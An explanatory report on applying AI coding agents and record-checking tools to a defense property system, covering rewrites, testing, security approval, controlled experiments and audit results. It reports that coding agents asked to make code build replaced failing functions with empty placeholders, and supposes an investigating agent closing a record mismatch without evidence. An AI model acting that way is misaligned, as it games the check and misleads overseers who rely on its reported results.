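The programmer first has to find out how the current rule works. In a system extended over two decades, this can take longer than the change itself. An agent can find every place in the code that links a stock number to a site and explain what each one does. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for this kind of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The add-on maps which parts of an old program depend on which others and lists the rules the program follows, each with a reference to the code it came from. A person approves the plan before the agent rewrites anything.

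The references let a programmer check that a rule is in the code, but they don't show why someone put it there. One military service might want the manual step so that a supervisor can ask whether the site may store a hazardous item. In old systems, such knowledge often exists only outside the code, according to *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026). Osmani warns that an unsupervised agent may then produce something that works but has the wrong design. Someone who knows the users has to determine why the rule exists.

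The agent then writes the change. It might add a setting, alter the receiving screen and update the database, then fix any errors that appear when it builds the program. The programmer still decides what the feature should do, such as whether a new stock number goes to every warehouse or only to those expecting a delivery.

Agents sometimes take shortcuts. Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. When he asked them to get the code to build, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

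A missing function is fairly easy to notice, but code that builds and looks right while behaving differently is harder to catch. In one case from the same project, the code that updated a list sat inside a safety check. The old language ran that check in every version of the program, but the new one drops such checks from the finished product. As a result, the list still updated in the programmers' test version but stopped doing so for users.

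### Tests, security scans and review

An agent can also write tests. One test for the stock number change could record the receipt of an item at one warehouse and check that the number doesn't appear at another. But if the agent has misread the request, its test may contain the same mistake and pass. It is safer for a person to supply the right answers, though the accounting rules already determine them for some parts of ELMS. For example, a $20 million simulator with a ten-year life must still have a book value of $8 million after six years when a programmer changes the code.

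Another check is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The add-on that Turner describes does this, and it also plants errors to see whether the tests catch them. The comparison is useful for changes that shouldn't affect the results. It can't confirm that a new feature is right, and it misses faults carried over from the old version. For example, a new screen that moved dates back a day, as the old one did, would pass.

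Security scanners search the code for known kinds of flaws, such as a form that lets an attacker send commands to the database, and for outside components with known weaknesses. AI can help sort real problems from false alarms and write fixes, while a person decides whether to accept any remaining risk. These checks are more likely to miss mistakes in permissions. If the new feature let an Army clerk change a Navy warehouse's catalog, the code might look normal because the rule against that access isn't written in it.

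Another programmer usually reviews a change before it is added to the main program, and AI can do a first round of that review. Sumner had at least two AI agents review each piece of Bun's new code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Among other things, they caught code that would have released the same block of memory twice.

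Uber uses agents in a similar process to remove old feature switches, the settings programmers use to turn functions on and off. The agents also repair any tests that fail as a result. A separate system validates each change, and then the team that owns the code reviews it. Uber has removed more than 16,000 switches and over a million lines of code this way, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). Removing old switches is closer to routine ELMS maintenance than a complete rewrite is. ELMS also has functions that stay off until an organization asks for them, and some of that code may no longer be needed.

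Human review can become the new bottleneck. Spotify uses an agent called Honk to update code across thousands of repositories, and *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) discusses the backlog that automated proposals can create. If agents doubled the number of changes to ELMS and the same people reviewed them, the changes would wait longer or the reviewers would read them less carefully.

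### Security approval and release

A government system also needs an authority to operate, which is formal security approval to run. The program office documents the system's protections, such as how it controls logins and encrypts data. Assessors test these protections, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The approval often lasts up to three years.

ELMS had four regular releases between mid-July and mid-September 2026, so it evidently doesn't need a new authority to operate for each one. Usually, security staff check whether a change affects the system's protections, and only significant changes go back to the senior official. Assigning stock numbers automatically would probably count as routine, but moving ELMS to a commercial cloud or connecting it to an AI model that reads property records probably would not. The larger parts of Leidos's modernization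 are therefore likely to face the slowest approvals.

AI can help with the paperwork by drafting descriptions of the protections and matching scan results to the requirements. Assessors still have to test the real system, because a draft could describe a protection that nobody has switched on. The Pentagon also allows continuous authorization, which lets a team that constantly monitors its system release changes without a separate approval each time. Continuous authorization would make faster coding more valuable, but it is unclear whether ELMS has it.

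Approvals limit the effect of coding agents. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* notes that agents can finish such projects in months but that "change management still sets the pace". Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

Staff install a release once it has its approvals. Scripts can do most of the installation, and AI can watch the error logs for problems, but someone has to decide whether to go back to an older version, as ELMS's developers did after the login fault in July 2026.

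### What faster coding does to a ten-week cycle

Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code takes 25 to 35 percent of the development cycle for software in general. If a change takes ten weeks from the day a programmer starts on it to the day users get it, and coding takes three of those weeks, halving the coding time with AI would shorten the cycle to 8.5 weeks.

In the table, testing and security approval take four of the other seven weeks. That split is an assumption.

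| Scenario | Coding | Testing and security approval | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| AI halves coding | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| AI halves coding, testing and approval | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 |

Halving the time for coding, testing and approval saves more than making coding instant. The gain would disappear if the agents' code needed an extra week and a half of testing, which would bring the cycle back to ten weeks.

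The release calendar also affects how soon users get a change. With a release every three weeks, a change that is ready a week and a half sooner reaches users three weeks earlier about half the time and no earlier the rest of the time.

The larger benefit would come from finishing more requests, since saving a week and a half hardly matters for one that has waited years on the control board's list. If coding also takes 30 percent of the labor on each change, halving coding time frees 15 percent of the hours, and the same team could complete about 18 percent more changes. The freed hours would slightly exceed the 13 percent that DLA could lose to rising wages by 2028. But the saving applies only to software changes, not to training or the call center.

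### Two large rewrites in 2026

The most impressive evidence for AI coding comes from engineers who used it to rewrite large programs in a new language. In May 2026, Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a 535,496-line program, from Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once at peak.

Model usage cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At Leidos's average 2024 billing rate of $105 an hour, $165,000 would pay for about nine months of one person's work.

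Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that was not yet on sale, but anyone can inspect much of the result. On one version of Linux, the new program passed more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks, and Sumner did not skip or delete any tests. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and corrected 128 bugs in the old version.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, estimated that it took around $120,000 in model use and roughly three weeks of his own time, according to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. He thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using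 Copilot*, says a rewrite of that size was unaffordable before agents.

GitHub's method would suit ELMS better than Bun's. Sumner translated all of Bun at once, whereas GitHub replaced one component at a time and kept releasing the product to users. GitHub split the work into 128 sets of changes and checked them with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). However, no human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

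These projects have made some of the skepticism about using AI on old software out of date. A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize a program of several million lines in months, and worried that board members in government would want to believe it. Bun's rewrite ran at a pace of almost 1.5 million lines a month. But Bun and the Copilot software are both smaller than the programs van Deursen had in mind, and much younger than ELMS.

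The warning still applies to ELMS in other ways. A rewrite suits agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, but many ELMS requests are for something the system has never done. According to Engineer's Codex, even in a rewrite agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behavior. In ELMS, some of that behavior depends on other organizations' software. An agent can test Bun on one machine, but it can't tell from the ELMS code alone how the GFP Module will respond to an unusual shipment message.

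Bun's huge set of tests was also essential, and Leidos has not published how thoroughly it tests ELMS. If ELMS lacks good tests, Leidos would have to write them first. Agents could help with that, but it would delay the visible gains. Mistakes could also do more harm in ELMS. One of Bun's 19 faults added a stray letter to the names of software packages on the screen, while a similar error in ELMS could put a wrong value into an organization's accounts.

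The rewrites are a better guide to mechanical work on ELMS, such as moving components to a newer version of .NET, replacing the old "Dpas" names in the code or updating message codes. These tasks have clear right answers that software can check, and agents could probably do much of this work already.

### What controlled experiments have found

Engineers tend to publish their successes, so experiments that randomly allow or forbid AI are a useful check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran one between February and June 2025 and found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

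METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR assigned each task at random to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took:

| Group | Estimated change with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning programmers | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
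| 47 new programmers | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed did not submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

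An outside analysis by a blogger who writes as TFD gives METR's explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6 percent speedup across the whole sample, but 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. It also gives reason to think that programmers were holding back such tasks. If they were, the real average would be higher.

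Like Leidos's ELMS programmers, METR's participants were experienced and worked on code they already knew. Their daily tasks also resembled ELMS maintenance more than a complete rewrite does. But METR timed individual tasks, which leaves out most of the waiting for approval and release. In the ten-week example, an 18 percent cut in coding time would save about four days.

The experiment also began before the model that rewrote Bun was available. Today's gain is probably larger, but METR's data can't show by how much.

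Programmers' impressions are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. Dubach notes that programmers in METR's first experiment believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down. A survey of Leidos's staff would therefore be weak evidence of a speedup on ELMS.

### Leidos's own record

Leidos announced its partnership with OpenAI on 22 January 2026, seven months before the ELMS contract seems to have begun. Leidos planned to build ChatGPT and OpenAI's platform for software developers into its core operational systems, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Leidos partner to deploy AI for federal agency missions*. Engineers from both companies would work together on specific government tasks.

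Ron Keesing, Leidos's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that the idea came partly from the company's own use of OpenAI's tools. He suggested supply chain monitoring, reporting, analytics and detecting problems as possible uses. These are closer to logistics work than to programming.

No public source found by early December 2026 links OpenAI's models to ELMS. Microsoft's tools are at least as plausible a choice for the ELMS programmers, subject to the Pentagon's limits on which models contractors may use. Leidos formed a partnership with Microsoft in 2023 to expand the use of generative AI in government, and ELMS runs on Microsoft's .NET platform. Microsoft began testing GitHub's coding agent on the code of .NET itself in May 2025.

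Leidos's most specific claims about faster software work come from its contract to run Navy and Marine Corps networks, which connect more than 425,000 devices. In September 2026 Leidos said that automation had delivered patches, or software corrections, to network devices 93 percent faster and sped up patching across the organization by 94 percent. These are the company's own figures, and it credits "automation" without mentioning AI, so ordinary scripts could explain the whole improvement.

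The figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose patching used to take ten days. Cutting that time by 93 percent would bring it down to about 17 hours, but if "93 percent faster" means that staff install 93 percent more patches a day, the same job would still take more than five days.

Either result would be useful on a large military network, but the Navy figures measure only how quickly Leidos distributes fixes that someone has already written. Distribution is probably a small part of the wait for a fix to ELMS, because people use it through a web browser and the program can update its central servers without installing anything on each user's computer.

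## How AI can check, correct and enter property records

Leidos has not announced any AI that would check, correct or enter property records in ELMS, though its promise to "streamline processes" could cover such work. DLA's existing automation in other parts of the agency is the best available guide to what it might accept here.

The simplest tools copy data from one fixed field to another, while the most ambitious would investigate a discrepancy and change the official record. Tools that don't depend on fixed rules can handle more kinds of error, but their own mistakes are harder to notice.

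### Bots that follow fixed rules

Robotic process automation is software that repeats a fixed sequence of steps a clerk would otherwise perform, and it doesn't require AI. The program, usually called a bot, opens the same screens and fills in the same fields as a person would.

In August 2026, ELMS users had to change capital codes by hand because of new thresholds for capital assets. That work is well suited to a bot, which could start with a list of affected items, open each record, check the cost and owner, change the code and log what it did. It would send any record that didn't fit the rule to a person.

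Bots typically fail by consistently applying a wrong rule. For example, a $12 million item is a capital asset for the Air Force but not for Special Operations Command. If the bot reads the wrong field to find the owner, it will give every such item the wrong code, and the log will list the changes as successful. Bots can also break when a new release moves a field on the screen. With a release every three weeks, someone would have to retest them constantly.

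Leidos controls the ELMS code, so it could often build a rule into the system instead of using a bot. Bots make more sense for tasks that involve both ELMS and software that Leidos can't change.

DLA has used bots since 2018. One handles billing for the more than 53,000 printers, scanners and other devices that the agency supplies. When an error left a bill out of the monthly run, employees had to create a sales order for it by hand. The bot took over that work in December 2020, and by the following February the team had used it to bill more than $1.5 million, according to *Pentagon's logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency* (Molinaro, 2021).

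At DLA Weapons Support, a branch of the agency, employees learn to build bots for work they already know. Their bots notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery and tidy up records after contract awards. Skelton (2026) reports in *Bot boost* that bots in 20 use cases completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours. The savings average roughly 14 minutes a record and add up to a year's work for about nine people. Skelton does not say how many records the bots got wrong.

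Marcus Miller, one of the employees who build the bots, told Skelton that a process has to be well defined and consistently followed before anyone can automate it. This could be a serious obstacle in ELMS, where more than 50 organizations may fill in the same form in different ways.

### Reading shipping papers

Another kind of tool reads a scan, photograph or PDF and turns it into entries on a form. When the $40,000 signal generator arrives at the repair shop, the clerk could photograph the packing list and invoice. Software would convert the images to text, and a model would identify the serial number, price and quantity. It would then compare them with the order and the catalog and produce a draft receipt for the clerk to check.

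The software's mistakes tend to look like valid entries. It may read an 8 as a B, take the part number for the serial number, or record a box of twelve batteries as one battery. A clerk who has just approved a hundred correct draft entries could easily approve an incorrect one without checking it.

Small error rates on single characters add up over a whole serial number. If the software reads 99.9 percent of characters correctly, and its errors are independent, about 1.2 percent of twelve-character serial numbers, or one in 84, will contain a mistake.

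This kind of AI is more useful for deliveries that come with only paper documents. When the data already exists electronically, using AI to read it from a printed page would only add errors. ELMS can receive some delivery data from Wide Area Workflow, and a scanner can read an item's unique identifier from a barcode.

AI may be even more useful for checking old records. A model could compare the price on the invoice attached to each record with the price in the system, which would catch errors such as $4,000 typed instead of $40,000. If the model misreads an invoice, someone wastes a minute checking it, but the official record doesn't change.

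### Matching records and finding unusual ones

When ELMS and a contractor both keep records of the same equipment, software can compare the two lists. It first pairs the items whose serial numbers match exactly. For the rest, a model takes items with the same stock number and scores how similar their serial numbers, locations, costs and dates are. For example, a generator recorded as "SG-40817" in ELMS is probably the same one the contractor recorded as "SG40817". The software then lists the probable matches and the items that appear in only one list.

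Near-identical items are hard to match to their records. Suppose the Air Force bought two generators with consecutive serial numbers and sent both to a contractor, who lost one and mistyped the last digit of the other's serial number. The model may not be able to tell which ELMS record belongs to the remaining generator, and a wrong guess would mark that generator as missing instead of the lost one.

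A related kind of model looks for unusual records in a single list. It learns from past records what is normal for each type of item and flags records that differ. For example, it would flag a generator listed at $4,000 if fifty others were listed at $40,000 each. That price may be correct, because the generator may have been bought used. The model has nothing to compare if the shop owns only one generator of that type. It would also miss a mistake that clerks made on all fifty records, because the error would look normal.

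In 2018 DLA listed inventory reconciliation among 26 processes that AI could improve, according to Reece. In November 2024 Shawn Lennon, the agency's deputy chief financial officer, said his team was still considering using AI to reconcile financial records with the inventory in DLA's own warehouse software. Employees were reviewing failed transactions by hand, and Lennon said there were too many to keep up with.

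All these models compare records with other records, so they can't check what is on a shelf, but DLA is experimenting with equipment that can. In January 2026 it demonstrated a kit that combines radio tags, AI and lidar, which measures distances with a laser, to build 3D models of a warehouse and track the stock, according to *DLA demonstrates AI toolkit for modern logistics* (Heyer, 2026). A radio tag can show that the generator is probably in the building, but not whether it works or what it cost.

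### How false alarms add up

A model can classify nearly every record correctly and still be wrong about most of the records it flags as errors. Suppose 1 percent of the 80 million records in ELMS contain an error, though measuring the real rate takes audits and physical counts. If a model catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct records, it will flag 720,000 records that contain errors and 792,000 that don't.

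There are then 800,000 wrong records, of which the model flags 720,000 and misses 80,000. It also flags 792,000 of the 79.2 million correct records. Fewer than half of its 1.5 million flags are right, even though it classifies almost 99 percent of all records correctly. This happens because correct records outnumber wrong ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

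Someone has to look into each flag. The table assumes that this takes 15 minutes and that a working year is 2,080 hours. The 15 minutes is close to the average time the bots at DLA Weapons Support saved per record.

| Correct records wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right | Staff hours | Full-time workers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720,000 | 792,000 | 48% | 378,000 | 182 |
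| 0.5% | 720,000 | 396,000 | 65% | 279,000 | 134 |
| 0.1% | 720,000 | 79,200 | 90% | 199,800 | 96 |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent nearly halves the work. Reducing it further would save little time, because the 720,000 real errors alone would take 180,000 hours. The 182 workers, spread over 50 organizations, would be fewer than four each, which may be acceptable for a one-time cleanup. But 15 minutes per flag is enough only for a check at a desk. A check could take half a day if someone has to cross a base to find a generator.

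Lowering the false-alarm rate usually means missing more errors, because the simplest way to do it is to have the model flag a record only when the evidence is strong. If the model caught only 60 percent of errors at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, 86 percent of its flags would be right, but 320,000 errors would go unnoticed. That might be fine for office chairs, but for rifles it would be better to accept more false alarms in order to catch more errors.

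The flags also become less reliable as the records improve. If only one record in a thousand were wrong, the original model would raise 72,000 true alarms and 799,200 false ones, so about one flag in twelve would be right. Staff would soon ignore the flags. One remedy is to keep a list of records people have already checked, so the model doesn't flag them again for the same reason.

Automatic correction would increase the number of wrong records at the 1 percent false-alarm rate. Even if the software fixed all 720,000 errors it caught, it would introduce errors into 792,000 correct records. With the 80,000 errors it missed, 872,000 records would then be wrong, up from 800,000. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the total would fall to 159,200. Leidos and DLA would therefore need to know a model's false-alarm rate on real ELMS records before letting it change any.

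### Agents that investigate a mismatch

An AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out a series of steps with software tools, could look for the cause of a mismatch before anyone changes the record. This should remove some false alarms, because the agent can gather evidence that was not available to a scoring model.

The agent could, for example, investigate the signal generator that reached the contractor on 4 June but that ELMS still lists as in transit in September. It starts with the open entry and permission to search ELMS, the GFP Module and the message logs. It finds the shipment message of 1 June, looks for the contractor's confirmation and compares the serial numbers. If the contractor confirmed the delivery, the agent looks for a receipt message that failed on its way back. It then drafts a correction that changes the status to "on loan" and attaches the evidence. Depending on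 its permissions, it either leaves the draft for an authorized person or posts the change itself.

An agent is most likely to go wrong when evidence is missing. If the contractor never confirmed the delivery, the crate may be lost or stolen. But an agent that has dealt with hundreds of lost messages might assume that the confirmation was lost too and close the entry by hand. Sumner's coding agents took a similar shortcut with their empty placeholders. In ELMS, the mismatch would disappear from the list, and nobody would have a reason to look for the generator.

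If an agent finds a matching record in the contractor's system and copies the entry into ELMS, the two systems will agree even if the entry is wrong, which can mislead people. A sensible design would make the agent show where each fact came from and leave the case open if it found no independent evidence.

DLA already uses AI agents to serve customers and support its IT systems, according to GovCIO Media's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*. Adarryl Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, said that customers mostly call to ask where their packages are, and that the help desk may have to search 24 or 25 systems to find out. An ELMS agent would also need to search across systems. The risk is much smaller in customer service, though, because a wrong answer about a package doesn't change the official record.

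The agency's next plans are closer to ELMS. In July 2026 DLA opened a temporary office, the Agency Transformation Center, to speed up its use of AI. One of its first projects is to show employees on a single screen how much of each item is in every DLA warehouse, down to the bin. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) also describes a plan from the center's director, Maj. Gen. Stephanie Howard, for agents that would run in the background and flag problems. She presented these agents as a future possibility, and flagging problems is a much more modest job than correcting them.

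### DLA's "agentic" bots

DLA had "nearly 200 agentic-AI bots" running autonomously by September 2026, according to the agency's chief information officer, cited in *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). Probably not all of these bots were AI agents in the usual sense, so DLA may have less experience to apply to ELMS than their number would suggest.

Ordinary bots could account for most of the number. DLA had automated 109 processes by February 2021, and 86 of them ran without human interaction, so "autonomously" doesn't imply AI. Later that year it had over 120 bots and was developing about 40 more a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA uses bots to automate processes, plans to boost bot development*. At that pace it would have passed 300 by September 2026 if it had retired none.

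In February 2026 Roberts still distinguished between bots, which he said could do the work of more than a dozen employees, and AI systems, which he said were not yet completely trustworthy (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). DLA may have built many new agents in the following seven months or added language models to old bots. More likely, the 200 agents include many programs that follow fixed rules.

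"Digital employee" is also a loose term. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts used it for a digital assistant that helps employees with work they already do, such as gathering data from scattered sources.

Most of the Defense Logistics Agency's (DLA) other figures are also counts of tools. Reece's count of over 55 models dates from March 2025, when DLA was also exploring more than 200 use cases. Those numbers are now well out of date, and they included projects that might never have worked. DLA has used a commercial AI analytics platform at its property disposal sites since early 2024 and is now testing it more widely, which is some evidence that the agency found it useful.

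The 18,000 hours saved at DLA Weapons Support are better evidence because they measure an effect, but the savings came from bots. DLA also handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Roberts said the next step was to stop orders from dropping out of the automated process and needing a person to fix them. It is hard to judge how well the automation works without knowing how many orders drop out.

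Roberts has also said that DLA looked at tools such as ChatGPT and decided that its main logistics work needed more accurate and deterministic systems. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. This makes it easier to test and to explain to an auditor, but the output can still be wrong, as it is with the bot that uses the wrong capital threshold.

Opinion within the agency may be shifting. Sean De Lorenzo, the deputy director of the transformation center, told Goulait that agentic AI had proven its worth. But Roberts wants AI to support decisions, not make them. In ELMS, that preference would favor using fixed-rule bots and models that flag records, and limiting agents to drafting corrections.

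DLA's supplier screening shows how hard it is to judge a model that flags risks from outside the agency. DLA uses several models to find vendors that may sell counterfeit, substandard or overpriced parts. According to *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* (Roberts, 2025), the models had analyzed 43,000 vendors by May 2025 and identified more than 19,000 as potentially high risk. One lead started an investigation that ended with a supplier pleading guilty. The supplier had certified parts as American-made but had them manufactured in Turkey.

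That case is a success, but we can't tell from it how many of the other flags are right, and Roberts gives no false-alarm rate. The models flagged 44 percent of all vendors. A buyer might still use such a broad warning to decide which bids to examine more closely, but in ELMS, flagging 44 percent of the records would give property officers about 35 million to check.

### Planning supplies in the field

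Leidos's partnership with Rune Technologies is for AI that predicts what troops will need, which is a different product from AI that maintains property records. Rune contributes the forecasting software, and Leidos contributes tools that generate possible courses of action for a commander.

Rune Technologies' main product, TyrOS, combines data on supply, transportation, maintenance, personnel and geography into a single view for military logisticians. The Army awarded the company a $99 million contract for TyrOS, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards $99 million contract for AI-enabled TyrOS logistics platform*. That is slightly more than the ELMS contract could pay Leidos over five years. Rune is also adding TyrOS to the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, an effort to modernize how commanders direct their forces.

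Leidos does not mention ELMS in its announcement of the Rune partnership. The only new hint of a connection is that Jason McCarthy, a Leidos executive, speaks for the company in both that announcement and the one about ELMS. The two projects may therefore share management, but not necessarily software.

To find out whether a deployed unit has everything it needs, a Marine planner has to search several databases for supply levels and maintenance records and combine the results in a spreadsheet, which can take days. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific is testing whether Manifest, a planning tool from the company Tagup, can do this in hours or less, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). The software is also meant to compare plans by cost, risk and effect on readiness.

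Tagup has loaded data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts into Manifest. The company says using it for Marine medical supplies cut purchasing costs by 25 percent and the amount of material handled by 30 percent, without harming readiness. But medical supplies are probably easier to plan for than spare parts for vehicles scattered across the Pacific. The trial is small, an extension of a $2.1 million research contract.

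Neither Leidos nor Defense One names ELMS as a data source for these tools, but any planning tool needs property and maintenance records from some source. Errors in those records can make the tool's advice wrong even when its forecast is right. Suppose the records list 30 spare fuel pumps at a forward base, but mechanics took ten without recording it. The tool correctly predicts that units will need 25 pumps over the next two months and recommends no shipment. The base runs out after about seven weeks, and five trucks wait for parts.

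The opposite mistake wastes money and shipping space. If pumps have arrived but still appear as in transit because a message got lost, the tool may order more, which will take up room that other cargo could have used. Missing repair records distort the forecast even when the stock count is perfect. If mechanics replace pumps without recording the work, the tool will underestimate how often pumps fail and recommend too few.

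Some of these errors cancel out in a large total. If half the bases have more pumps than their records show and half have fewer, the total for the whole Pacific may be nearly right. But Tagup's chief executive, Jon Garrity, told Defense One that the advantage of AI is that it can build plans from every service request and piece of inventory, detail that headquarters used to work without. A single wrong record is more likely to distort a plan for one base that relies on such detail than a plan based on totals.

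Faster planning can make this worse. A planner who spends days on a spreadsheet might notice that a unit with six trucks seems to own 400 tires, but may never see that number when given three finished plans in an hour. Software for contested areas also has to keep working when the network is down, and its data becomes more outdated each day it is offline.

Gen. Randall Reed, who leads the military's transportation command, has warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). The base with ten missing pumps got bad advice even though no adversary had interfered. A planning tool could lower the risk of such mistakes by showing when someone last counted the pumps, so that a planner could ask for a new count before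 relying on an old one.

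## What audits show about the records

The value of an AI tool that checks ELMS depends on how many records are wrong, and no system-wide error rate is public. Auditors have tested small samples of its records and found few errors. They found far more in an older Air Force system whose equipment records may move into ELMS.

### Testing records in both directions

In an existence test, an auditor picks a sample of entries from the records and looks for each item at the site. In a completeness test, the auditor picks items at the site and looks for each one in the records.

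Auditors need both tests because each misses mistakes that the other catches. An empty property book would pass an existence test because it lists nothing to look for. A completeness test would not catch a book that listed every truck twice, since every truck on the lot would have an entry.

The Army had some double entries of this kind, according to Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026). Staff entering the serial numbers of vehicles under repair sometimes typed the letter O instead of a zero. The maintenance system then registered the vehicle as a new one, so the records showed more trucks than the Army owned. An existence test can expose this mistake because the auditor looks for the recorded truck and can't find it.

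An item can pass both tests and still have the wrong price in the records. Auditors need invoices and contracts to check what it cost and whether the government owns it.

### What GAO found at five Air Force sites

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran both tests at five places where contractors hold Air Force equipment. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) covers three property systems. One tracks pods that attach to aircraft, and GAO found no errors in its 187 records at a Raytheon plant in Arizona. The other two are ELMS, under its old name DPAS, and the Stock Control System (D035).

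| System and site | Records at the site | Errors in existence test | Errors in completeness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAS, Sheppard Air Force Base, Texas | 1,851 | 0 of 73 | 2 of 17 |
| DPAS, Eglin Air Force Base, Florida | 324 | 0 of 61 | None |
| D035, Reliance Test & Technology, Eglin | 140 | 14 of 58 | 4 of 38 |
| D035, Standard Aero, San Antonio, Texas | 1,085 | 31 of 68 | 27 of 36 |

GAO verified every record it sampled from DPAS. Its auditors also picked 17 items at Sheppard and could not at first trace two of them to the system. One had an inaccurate label, which the Air Force has corrected, and the other was not in DPAS.

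GAO says in its summary that auditors testing the D035 records could not locate 18 of 96 items at Reliance and 58 of 104 at Standard Aero. Those figures combine the two tests, so they include items that auditors had in front of them but could not match to a record. At Standard Aero, only 11 items were actually missing.

The samples are too small to show that DPAS is nearly free of errors. If 1 percent of the records at the two bases were wrong, a sample of 134 would still contain no errors about a quarter of the time. Even if the two bases were typical of all ELMS users, GAO's result would fit any error rate from zero to about 2 percent. At 2 percent, 80 million records would contain 1.6 million mistakes.

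There is also little reason to think the bases were typical. GAO tested only equipment that contractors held, and it chose the bases partly for their location and number of items. Its DPAS samples came from only one of the system's more than 50 user organizations.

The comparison with D035 is not entirely fair, because the DPAS records covered items such as trucks and other vehicles, which are hard to lose, while the D035 items included an oscilloscope and a torque adapter. The results from Eglin are still striking because GAO tested both systems there. It found no errors in 61 DPAS records and 14 in 58 D035 records. Differences in software, equipment and contractors may each explain part of that gap.

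### What would fix the errors in D035

D035 has no field for serial numbers. If a contractor holds five identical oscilloscopes and returns one, the Air Force can't tell from D035 which one it was. GAO could test the government's records only by using serial numbers from the contractors those records were supposed to track.

GAO also said D035 lacked item descriptions. The Air Force disputed this, but the data it had given GAO contained none.

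The 14 errors at Reliance had a different cause. All 14 items, including a signal generator, had already gone back to the Air Force, but D035 still listed them as with the contractor. Under Air Force policy, the program office should form a team to write instructions for each return, and a loan control officer should then clear the item from the system. The program office had not formed this team, and contractors arranged returns directly with logistics staff, so the loan control officer may never have heard about them. As a result, the Air Force could buy a signal generator when it already had an identical one in its warehouse.

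GAO doesn't sort the 76 errors by remedy, but a rough sorting is possible.

| Error | Number | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| On site but not in D035 | 24 | Someone to identify the item and add a record |
| Quantity did not match | 18 | A new count and regular comparison with the contractor's records |
| Returned, but still listed with the contractor | 14 | Following the return procedure |
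| Missing | 11 | A search and, if that fails, a loss report |
| Several possible records for one item | 6 | Serial numbers in the database |
| Material listed as equipment | 3 | A model that flags unlikely categories |

AI could probably deal with the three misclassified items by comparing their descriptions with those of similar items, once the descriptions are in the data. It could also help with some of the others. For example, a model that reads contractors' shipping papers could alert the loan control officer that a signal generator was being returned, even if nobody had formed a team.

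AI would be less useful for most of the 24 items that were not in D035. At Standard Aero, 21 of them were not in the contractor's system either. A model would have had no records to compare, and someone had to find the items by walking through the building.

Natasha Anderson, the Army's director of financial operations and accounting, told Reuters that the Army wants machine learning to flag recurring mistakes such as the letter O typed for a zero. Machine learning could help with mistakes nobody has thought of yet, but this one doesn't need AI. A simple rule could treat the two characters as the same when searching for an existing vehicle, or mechanics could scan a barcode.

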